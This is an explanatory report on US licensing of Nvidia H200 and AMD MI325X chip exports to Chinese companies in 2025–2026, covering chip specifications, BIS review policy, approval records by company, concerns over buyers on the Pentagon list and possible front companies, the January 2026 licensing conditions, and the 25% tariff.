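# US licenses for Nvidia H200 sales to Chinese companies, and why the chips did not ship in May 2026

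## What is the H200, and how did its sale to China become legal?

The H200 is an artificial intelligence chip that the American company Nvidia makes for data centers. US export rules in effect kept it out of China until December 2025, when President Donald Trump said "approved customers" there could buy it. The Commerce Department then began to license individual buyers. On May 14, 2026, Reuters reported that the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies and that none of them had received a chip. Small deliveries followed in the summer, and on November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping. The earlier case of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, had shown that a US license does not guarantee a sale.

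### The chip

The H200 is a graphics processing unit, or GPU, that Nvidia announced in November 2023 (Nvidia, 2023). Using an AI model means multiplying and adding its parameters, a very large set of numbers, billions of times. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a GPU does thousands at once. Chipmakers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, but the design also suits AI. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which also includes the H100 and the H20. The newer generation, Blackwell, remains off limits to China.

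AI chips are used to train models and to run them. In training, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusts its parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. Training a large model can take thousands of chips weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. Running a finished model, called inference, leaves the parameters fixed. The model answers a user's question one fragment of a word at a time. The chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each fragment, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can answer. Training now includes some inference, because developers train models partly by having them generate answers and rewarding the good ones.

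The following specifications for the main version of the H200 combine figures from Nvidia's product page and Lenovo Press, the technical publishing arm of the server maker Lenovo.

| Property | H200 | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with 8-bit numbers | 1,979 teraFLOPS (3,958 with sparsity) | Arithmetic at low precision, common in inference |
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 990 teraFLOPS (1,979 with sparsity) | Arithmetic at higher precision, common in training |
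| Memory | 141 gigabytes | How large a model fits on one chip |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 terabytes per second | How fast the chip can read the parameters |
| Link to other GPUs | 900 gigabytes per second | How well many chips work as one |
| Power draw | Up to 700 watts | Electricity and cooling |

A teraFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. Nvidia advertises the higher speed in each pair, which applies only to models that use "structural sparsity". This means the developer has set some of the model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. The lower speed applies to models without it.

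The H200's biggest improvement over the H100 is its memory. It was the first GPU with HBM3e, a type of high-bandwidth memory, which is made of chips stacked in layers and mounted beside the processor. By Nvidia's figures, it has nearly double the H100's memory capacity and about 1.4 times its bandwidth. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which nearly fills one H200. The chip can read its whole memory about 34 times a second, so one user of such a model could get at most about 34 word fragments a second from a single chip. Operators reach far higher totals by answering many users at once, which more memory also helps them do. Nvidia reported that the H200 ran Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast as the H100, with the H200 handling 32 requests at a time and the H100 only eight.

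The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip when Trump moved to allow its sale to China. Nvidia said on its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that November, that Blackwell delivered ten times the performance per watt of the H200 on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. That is the vendor's own figure for a single model, and the ratio may not hold for other tasks. Still, the H200 was a full-strength product that American customers were using, unlike the chips Nvidia had previously designed for China.

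### How an export license works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system, keeping a list of controlled goods and setting out which destinations require a license. The law covers the H200 even though TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's advanced chips. Foreign-made goods fall under US controls if they contain more than a minimal share of American content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

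An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. Under *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the licensing section of BIS's regulations, officials examine the item, its intended use, the reliability of everyone involved and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats silence as no objection. If the agencies disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees and can reach the president. The regulations limit the whole process to 90 days, but some steps, such as background checks on the buyer and talks over conditions, don't count toward that limit.

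A license for goods names the parties and the permitted use, caps the quantity and dollar value, and normally lasts four years. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it at any time without notice, and can order the return of a shipment already on its way. This makes it hard to plan a data center, because a buyer who designs one around thousands of chips may receive only some of them.

BIS also sets a review policy for each type of export, which is the starting point for its decision. Under a "presumption of denial", which applied to the H200 for China until January 2026, officials normally refuse. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers regard such a policy as effectively a ban. However, according to its report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS made clear in October 2023 that officials could still consider and approve individual applications. Under "case-by-case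 review", which replaced that policy for the H200, officials judge each application on its merits, with no starting bias toward refusal or approval. When BIS made the same change for space launch technology in 2025, an official told Export Compliance Daily (2025), a trade publication, that the new policy was "not an automatic approval" and that BIS would look at each transaction, including the risk of diversion to a military program.

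### Approved, shipped and imported

Much of the confusion about the H200 numbers comes from news reports that use "sold", "cleared" and "delivered" loosely, although these are three different stages.

A chip is *approved* once a US license covers it. Approval does not require Nvidia to sell the chip, the customer to order it, or the Chinese government to let it in. A chip is *shipped* when Nvidia sends it to China, and *imported* when Chinese authorities let it into the mainland.

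The last two stages, shipment and import, can happen at different times because of Hong Kong. *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) ended BIS's distinction between Hong Kong and the rest of China for most export-control purposes, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory. Under US export rules, an H200 that lands in Hong Kong has therefore reached China and needs the same license as one bound for Shanghai. But Hong Kong operates its own customs system, so a chip can sit in a warehouse there for months while its owner waits for permission to bring it into mainland China.

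Suppose BIS licenses a company to buy 1,000 chips, Nvidia sends 400 of them to Hong Kong, and mainland customs officers admit 100. The company then has 1,000 chips approved, 400 shipped and 100 imported, and a headline could correctly use any of these figures. Revenue is a fourth measure, which counts dollars and depends on when Nvidia books the sale.

### From the first controls to the H20

The United States began restricting AI chips for China in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, the aim was to preserve the American lead in advanced chips and slow China's progress in computing, including for defense and intelligence. Nvidia's *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) begins its history of the controls in August 2022, with restrictions on the company's A100 and H100 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a broad set of rules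 that October.

Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just under the limits. For the A800 and H800, it cut the speed of the link between GPUs to 400 gigabytes per second, which made the chips less suited to working in large groups. They were still useful, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS added two further tests, which the A800 and H800 failed. "Total processing performance" combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and "performance density" relates that figure to the chip's size. BIS also extended the license requirement to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent, so that a buyer could not avoid it by taking delivery in another country.

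In November 2023 Nvidia announced another set of chips for China. The most important was the H20, a modified H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory. The 2023 tests focused on arithmetic, so a chip with weak arithmetic but strong memory could pass them, and inference needs memory most. David Feith said in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the H20's memory bandwidth made it useful for deploying AI on a large scale.

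The second Trump administration blocked the H20 and later allowed it. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia it would need a license to send China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the government said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14, officials said the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". In its next quarterly results, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the restriction, another $2.5 billion that it could not ship, and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

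The policy was supposed to last indefinitely, but the administration reversed it about three months later, in July, and licenses followed. *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations* (Paoli, 2025, in *Fortune*) dates the first licenses to July, while Nvidia's own filing gives August. The policy probably changed in July, and Nvidia probably received licenses it could use in August.

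In August the administration announced a plan to take 15% of the proceeds from licensed sales to China by Nvidia and its rival AMD. Nvidia later said that officials had expressed an expectation of "15% or more", and noted that the government never published a regulation to put it into effect. The plan's legality was also doubtful. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that ECRA forbids BIS to charge for considering or issuing a license.

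There was very little revenue to share. Nvidia made no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. In August it estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, but it left the sum out of its forecast. It sold about $50 million worth that quarter. Chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors in November that large orders "never materialized", and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Nvidia's total revenue under the H20 licenses was about $60 million, a little over 1% of what it had sold in the weeks before the April restriction.

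Chinese government pressure is the most likely reason for a fall that steep. Chinese competitors were improving, but customers who are buying billions of dollars' worth of a product do not usually drop it within a few months because a rival has become somewhat better. China's internet regulator had raised security concerns about the H20 in July, just as Washington was preparing to allow its sale again. By September the regulator had also effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia said in its filing that the Chinese government encouraged customers to buy from domestic competitors and discouraged them from purchasing, importing or using Nvidia's data-center products, including those built to comply with US rules.

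### The December 2025 announcement

Trump announced the H200 decision on Truth Social on December 8, 2025. The decision followed weeks of discussion with advisers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Trump wrote that he had told Chinese President Xi Jinping that Nvidia could ship H200s to approved customers in China and elsewhere, under conditions that protected national security, and that Xi had "responded positively". The United States would receive 25%. The same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American chipmakers.

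The German broadcaster DW called the decision a notable shift, because the Biden administration had heavily restricted such sales over concern that the Chinese military could use the chips. The decision also went well beyond the H20 licenses. The H20 was designed with reduced computing power to meet US limits, whereas the H200 was the strongest version of the Hopper design.

Trump gave mainly economic reasons for the policy. In the Truth Social post (2025), he said it would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. He accused the Biden administration of forcing companies to spend billions of dollars on "degraded" products "that nobody wanted". The claim that nobody wanted them does not fit Nvidia's sales, which included $4.6 billion worth of the H20 in a single quarter before Trump's own administration restricted the chip. Fortune (2025) described two competing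 concerns behind the decision: that advanced chips would help China compete with the United States in AI, and that American companies such as Nvidia should supply the world's AI developers.

Nvidia had been making the second argument for months. In August it had asked for permission to sell China a modified version of Blackwell, which would have been a larger concession than the H200. On the November earnings call, Kress said that the company was disappointed that it couldn't ship more competitive products to China, and that America "must win the support of every developer", including Chinese ones. Nvidia's forecast at the time assumed no revenue from data-center computing chips in China. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia's shares gained 3% after the news site Semafor reported that the decision was coming, then rose another 2% in after-hours trading.

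Trump did not say which customers were approved, how many chips they could buy, or what the 25% was a percentage of. The administration later made it a tariff on chips entering the United States on their way to China. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) noted that Beijing had told companies not to use American technology, so it was also unclear whether the decision would lead to any new sales.

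The presumption of denial still applied on December 8 because the social media post did not amend the federal regulation. The regulation changed on January 15, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, provided that exporters met a list of conditions.

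## Which Chinese companies were cleared, and for how many chips?

By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to companies in China. About 580,000 were Nvidia H200s, and the other roughly 300,000 were AMD's comparable MI325X. Tencent and ByteDance had the largest known approvals, at 150,000 chips each. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the BIS licensing records containing these figures on November 19. Until then, most public information about the licenses came from the May 14 Reuters report, which described about ten buyers and a limit of 75,000 chips each.

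### The Reuters report of May 14

Reuters named four of the buyers: Alibaba, an online shopping and cloud computing company; Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat; ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok; and JD.com, an online retailer. The Commerce Department had also approved a handful of distributors, which pass chips on to the companies that will use them. They included Lenovo, a computer maker, and Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles electronics for other firms. Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips.

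The report relied on three unnamed people briefed on the licenses, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. BIS normally keeps license applications confidential, so outsiders could not check their account against official records. Lenovo confirmed its own approval in a statement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also said on the record that Beijing was holding up purchases, which gave some support to the claim about deliveries. But the number of buyers, most of the names and the 75,000-chip limit depended on the unnamed sources.

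News outlets that summarized the report disagreed about whether Lenovo and Foxconn were among the ten buyers. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* includes them, while The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* describes them as distribution partners with export licenses. The licenses allowed each buyer up to 75,000 chips, so ten buyers could have bought at most 750,000 H200s. If Lenovo and Foxconn only passed chips on to others, the remaining eight could have bought at most 600,000.

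### The records released on November 19

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records under a provision of the Export Control Reform Act. They include a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summary dated May 11, three days before the Reuters report. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), the approvals in the summary cover 21 license applications, and companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips in all. AMD's chips appear beside Nvidia's because the January rule that opened the way for H200 sales also covered the MI325X, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

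The committee described the period as December 2025 through May 2026, but a summary dated May 11 leaves out any license that BIS granted later. BIS probably did grant some after that date. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported on July 15 that the group of licensed buyers was growing.

The table below shows the approvals by company, combining the committee's totals with the breakdown in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The last column shows which companies the committee identified as on the Pentagon list, which names companies that the US Defense Department says are tied to China's military.

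| Company | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Total approved by May 11 | Identified as on the Pentagon list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 | Yes |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Baidu (search engine) | 43,000 | 0 | 43,000 | Yes |
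| BYD (electric cars) | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Remaining recipients | 307,868 | 0 | 307,868 | Unclear |
| All | 579,868 | 300,000 | 879,868 | |

The four AMD approvals add up to exactly 300,000 chips. *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026), a post on a financial blog, gives the same AMD total. The blog would be a weak source on its own, but its figures for Nvidia and AMD also add up to BIS's total.

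More than half of the H200s, 307,868, were for recipients the table doesn't name. JD.com is probably one of them, since Reuters named it as a buyer in May. If the 75,000 limit applied to all of them, there must have been at least five, because four could account for at most 300,000 chips. With the five named H200 buyers, that makes at least ten recipients, which fits the "about ten" in the Reuters report.

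The records support Reuters on other points too. Three of its four named buyers appear in the table, and the largest H200 approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips. BIS marked the licenses "Approved, not shipped", which matches the report that Nvidia had delivered nothing. In July, a senior Commerce official told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

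BIS licensed 579,868 Nvidia H200 chips. Multiplying ten buyers by the maximum of 75,000 chips each gives 750,000, which is about 170,000 too high because some buyers got far less than the maximum. The widely reported total of nearly 900,000 also includes AMD chips, which made up about a third of everything BIS approved.

### Why Tencent's total is twice the reported limit

Tencent's 150,000 chips come from two approvals. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia received permission to sell 75,000 to Tencent Technology, and AMD received permission to sell 75,000 to Oriental Power Holdings, a wholly owned Tencent subsidiary. Tencent therefore did not exceed the limit Reuters had reported, which applied only to the H200. ByteDance's approvals were also split, with 75,000 Nvidia chips for Beijing ByteDance Technology and 75,000 AMD chips for a subsidiary, Beijing Zitiao Network Technology.

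It is less clear whether BIS allowed each company 75,000 chips from each supplier or 75,000 for each legal entity that applied to receive them. The Tencent and ByteDance cases fit either reading, because in both, the AMD chips were for a different entity as well as from a different supplier. Large Chinese technology companies have many subsidiaries, and only a limit on each entity would let a company raise its allowance by having more of them apply.

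Reports in August gave another number. Washington had cleared some Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) said more cautiously that the allowance was "understood to be" up to 100,000.

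None of the companies named in the May records had approval for that many H200s. BIS may have raised the limit after May 11, perhaps when it licensed more buyers in the summer, or the sources for the August reports may have been mistaken or given a rounded number. For licenses granted by May 11, the 75,000 figure is better supported because it matches BIS's own tables, but the limit after that date is uncertain.

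### How much of the request BIS approved

BIS approved 25.5% of the chips that companies had asked to sell. Stacy Rasgon, a senior analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told CNBC that the approvals were "not that many" and that BIS did not seem to be approving everything it received, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

The ratio is weaker evidence of careful review than it seems, because it depends on how much the companies requested. On December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the policy, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent, about an eighth of all the chips requested. By May 11, BIS had approved 75,000 of them, about a sixth. A license only sets a maximum, so an exporter has reason to ask for more than it expects to sell. The 3.4 million total is therefore a poor measure of how many chips Chinese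 companies were ready to buy.

The sizes of the approvals also suggest that BIS applied a standard limit. Seven of the nine approvals for named companies in the table are for exactly 75,000 chips, and separate assessments of each buyer's needs and risks would be unlikely to produce the same number seven times. More likely, BIS first set a maximum per buyer and then decided which buyers qualified. In that case, the 25% figure mostly reflects how far the requests exceeded the limit. Baidu and BYD received smaller amounts, perhaps because Nvidia requested fewer chips for them.

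BIS turned down some of the applications for the other 2.6 million chips and may still have been considering others on May 11. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that the agency had given Congress information on denials as well as approvals.

### Buyers on the Pentagon list

The Pentagon list is also called the Section 1260H list, after the part of a 2021 defense law that requires it. It restricts the Defense Department's dealings with listed companies but does not stop other American companies from selling to them, so BIS could legally approve chips for a company on the list. Still, a listing shows that the Defense Department considers the company a security concern.

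The committee identified four of the approved buyers as on the 2026 list: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD. Together they had approval for 272,000 chips, about 31% of all the approved chips. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the same total. The four companies accounted for 197,000 H200s, or 34% of Nvidia's total, and Tencent's 75,000 AMD chips made up a quarter of AMD's. The overall share would be higher if any of the remaining recipients were also on the list.

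Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that companies on the list had received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China. He said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had conducted a serious national security review before granting the licenses. The percentage is correct for approvals, but the records do not show how many chips each company received.

The timing weakens part of this criticism. The Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Inquisitr cites. BIS therefore had no published designation to consider for those companies. But the Pentagon had added Tencent in January 2025, well before Nvidia applied, so BIS approved 150,000 chips for a company that the Pentagon had already publicly linked to China's military.

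Officials may still have known about the military concerns. The Defense Department can review export license applications, and it probably spends months gathering evidence before adding a company to its list. Defense officials could therefore have objected before the designation became public. The BIS spokesperson told CNBC that several government agencies consult on licensing decisions, but did not say what the Defense Department had recommended in these cases. That recommendation would be the best evidence of whether the government overlooked the concerns or considered them and approved the sales anyway.

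Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. A place on the list is an allegation by the US government. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a republished Reuters story, describes the companies as "alleged" to have military backing. The listing does not show that a company would have used these chips for military work.

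### Companies that would handle the chips

An H200 has to be built into a server, with ordinary processors, networking equipment and cooling, before anyone can use it. The buyer often pays another company to do this. Nvidia's applications therefore named companies besides the buyers, and those companies became the committee's main concern about smuggling.

The committee highlighted Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems, which appeared on several Nvidia applications. The New York Times had already reported in early November that the addresses of Maginfra and New Matrix, which both had US clearance to obtain H200s, led to empty offices. Receptionists in the buildings did not recognize the companies' names, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the investigation.

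The Times also found links to companies under US sanctions. New Matrix's founder, Li Bin, had ties to Wise Road, which is on a US blacklist, and to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip company. Maginfra shared patents and staff with Inspur, a server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023 for supporting China's military. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), which summarized the investigation, the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers.

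About two dozen companies had received licenses by the time of the investigation, HardverFokusz.hu reported. That is more than twice the number of buyers in the May report. The newspaper may have counted server assemblers and distributors as well as buyers, and BIS had also approved more companies since May. One of the two dozen, Zhejiang Yindun, had ties to military suppliers. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the newspaper that chips meant for server assembly could end up with companies barred from having them.

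The committee's allegations vary in strength. Mast called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies" and suspected "smuggling fronts". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the press release that accompanied the records, calls the companies "possible" fronts. The committee's written summary is the most cautious, saying only that public reports have raised questions about the risk that Maginfra, New Matrix and Aivres would divert chips to other users.

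Empty offices and staff shared with a blacklisted company are good reasons to investigate, but they do not prove smuggling. The licensing records cannot prove it either, because none of the licensed chips had shipped when BIS compiled the records. It is also unclear whether BIS approved sales to the two companies. The newspaper's investigation treated them as already cleared, but Mast said the matter would be of "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved the sales.

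Every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to the committee. If the press reports about Maginfra and New Matrix are accurate, an application that relied on either company should have looked riskier than one that relied on an established server maker. Identical ratings could not have helped officials tell the two apart.

Neither Maginfra nor New Matrix replied to CNBC's requests for comment. Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo defended the licensing process as a whole, saying the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Nvidia also told the Washington Examiner that the few shipments it had made were legal and authorized by BIS. AMD said it complies with US export laws and has rigorous processes for doing so.

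### How long the approvals took

Inquisitr reported that Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said BIS seemed to have approved the licenses "with little scrutiny". But Nvidia's Rizzo said the review and licensing took "more than half a year".

BIS had approved all 879,868 chips within about five months of Trump's December 8 announcement and within four months of the January 15 rule. The "more than half a year" that Nvidia cited must therefore include either discussions before the announcement or licensing work after May 11. Four months is longer than the usual 90-day limit, so the approvals were not unusually quick by that standard. But a long review is not always a careful one, and only BIS's internal files would show how closely staff examined each application.

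After the records came out, the Commerce Department defended its approach by citing the January rule. It said applicants must meet significant additional national security requirements under the rule before BIS will consider an application case by case. Those requirements cover the supply of chips to American customers, the Chinese buyer's screening procedures and independent testing in the United States.

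## What did a US license require before a chip could go to China?

A chip had to fall below two performance limits, and its exporter had to make nine certifications about American supply, independent testing and the buyer. The chip also had to pass through the United States, where it became subject to a 25% tariff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the licensing terms in a rule on January 15, 2026, the day after Trump signed the proclamation imposing the tariff.

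Meeting the terms only qualified an application for case-by-case review, and officials could still refuse it.

### Which chips qualified

The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance, or TPP, measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, adjusted for the precision of the numbers it works with. The formula appears in the tariff proclamation, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026):

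TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do each second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Product datasheets count this as two operations, so the formula doubles MacTOPS. In practice, TPP is the speed on the datasheet multiplied by the number of bits.

Nvidia advertises 3,958 teraFLOPS for the H200 with 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes structural sparsity, and the formula uses the speed without it, which is half as high:

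1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit speed gives the same TPP, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. The H200 therefore has about 75% of the permitted TPP, and its memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second is about 74% of the limit. If BIS had used the advertised speed, the H200's TPP would have been 31,664 and the chip would not have qualified.

AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names as a qualifying chip, comes much closer to the limit. The tariff covers two narrow performance bands. The H200 falls in the lower band, and the MI325X probably falls in the upper one, which starts at a TPP of 20,800. That would put the MI325X within 1% of the licensing limit. BIS seems to have set the limit just high enough to allow it.

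On these figures, Nvidia could design a new chip a third more powerful than the H200 and still stay under the limit, much as it designed the A800, H800 and H20 around earlier rules. According to its summary, the January rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States, which would prevent this. The binding text does not repeat that condition, but it caps exports to China at half of a chip's US shipments, so a chip that Nvidia made only for China would have a cap of zero. It is less clear how the rule would treat a new chip that Nvidia sold in both countries.

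The new policy also applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials still presume denial for chips shipped directly from Taiwan, resales between Chinese companies, and Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. For example, ByteDance could seek case-by-case review for a data center in Beijing, but not for one in Malaysia.

### Who vouched for the conditions

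The exporter makes all nine certifications, even those about what happens inside the buyer's data center. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts by any method it considers appropriate. Since the rule doesn't list those methods, the last column of the table below gives the checks that would probably be most useful.

| Condition | Who supplies the evidence | What could confirm it |
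|---|---|---|
| Enough supply for US customers | Nvidia | Order books, delivery dates and factory schedules |
| Exports of no more than half of US shipments | Nvidia | Sales and customs records |
| Performance no higher than stated | An independent US laboratory | Tests on sample chips |
| No military or weapons use | Nvidia, relying on the buyer | Site visits and intelligence |
| Screening of the buyer's own customers | The buyer, through Nvidia | An audit of customer records |
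| Physical security | The buyer, through Nvidia | An inspection of the data center |
| Limits on remote users | The buyer, through Nvidia | Records of who logged in |

An exporter doesn't have to finish this work before BIS approves a license. A commitment to submit the certifications before export is enough to qualify for case-by-case review. Approval is therefore weak evidence that a sale has met the conditions, especially if the chips have not shipped.

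BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year. It estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That is very little time for nine certifications with supporting data, though agencies produce these estimates to satisfy a federal paperwork law, and they are often rough.

### Supply, volume and testing

Nvidia must show that exports to China will not delay any order from a US customer. This requirement covers all its advanced chips, so a late Blackwell delivery to an American cloud company would count. Nvidia must also certify that the exports will not divert foundry capacity (production time at companies such as TSMC) from chips for American users.

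The effect of this condition depends on how strictly BIS reads it. The lawyer Vivian Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, notes that TSMC uses the same manufacturing processes for the H200 as for Nvidia's newer chips. On a strict reading, almost any new H200 for China would use capacity that could have served an American customer, so Nvidia could export little beyond its existing stock. On a loose reading, Nvidia would only need to show that American customers were getting their chips within normal lead times, which the rule allows for. BIS can ask for order data, but it can't easily establish what TSMC would have made instead.

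The volume cap limits total exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of shipments of the same chip to US customers, so China can receive at most a third of the two countries' combined total. The rule measures both amounts in TPP, which is the same as counting units for a single version of a chip. The US total includes all shipments since the chip's launch, so Nvidia can count H200s it sold years ago.

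Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1,159,736 H200s to American customers to ship all 579,868 that BIS had approved for China by May 11. AMD would need to have shipped 600,000 MI325Xs to American customers to use its 300,000 approvals, which would be hard for a company with a much smaller share of the market. BIS can check these totals against company records, but outsiders cannot.

An independent laboratory must also review each shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters and do its testing in the country, and its fee must be its only financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample it chooses from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, which suspends case-by-case review for exporters that use it until they find another.

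The measures in the rule all concern performance: TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of connections to other chips. The White House called the testing a "security review", according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that it would verify "performance and security". The tests could catch a shipment of stronger chips labeled as H200s, but they can't show who will use the chips, which is the harder security problem.

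### The buyer and its users

Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale can be on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's main trade blacklist. The rule does not bar companies for being on the Pentagon list.

Military use is hard to rule out because a large technology company can run a shopping app and a defense project on the same chips. US officials also can't inspect a data center in China without the Chinese government's cooperation.

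An organization can use a chip without owning it by renting computing power over the internet. The buyer must therefore describe its "know your customer" procedures, its methods for checking who its customers are and keeping prohibited ones out. Nvidia must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.

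Some of the limits also cover AI models that a buyer trains on the chips. Unless BIS agrees, a company that rents out computing power cannot transfer a model's weights (the parameters learned in training) to users not disclosed in the license application. It also cannot give military users or blacklisted companies remote access to the model. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. Read literally, the condition on weights would stop it from publishing any model it trained on licensed H200s. BIS may not have intended this, and it would struggle to prove which chips Alibaba had used.

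Nvidia resisted some of the terms, including the know-your-customer requirements, according to a February Reuters report summarized in *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (Tahir, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had to comply. Nvidia had reason to object because the rule makes it certify how a buyer will behave, but it has little ability to see who uses a chip after the sale.

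The customer screening and physical security requirements apply to the "ultimate consignee", the company that finally receives the chips. The rule sets no equivalent standard for companies that build the servers. The ban on blacklisted parties covers server builders, but it does not automatically exclude a company with ties to a blacklisted one. This may help explain how New Matrix, which Times of AI described as having an empty office, could get clearance to assemble H200 servers.

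Pressure to move quickly may have weakened the checks further. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Kessler publicly defended the rule by arguing that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. That argument depends on BIS having the time and staff to enforce the conditions.

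### The 25% charge

The government's 25% is legally an import tariff, though many reports described it as a share of Nvidia's revenue. Trump imposed it by proclamation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. The proclamation cites a Commerce Department finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs.

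The proclamation puts a 25% duty on chips in the two performance bands, then exempts most of those that will stay in the United States. The exemptions cover chips for large data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, industry and government, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The proclamation does not mention China, but it has no exemption for chips headed to another country. It also rules out "drawback", a refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

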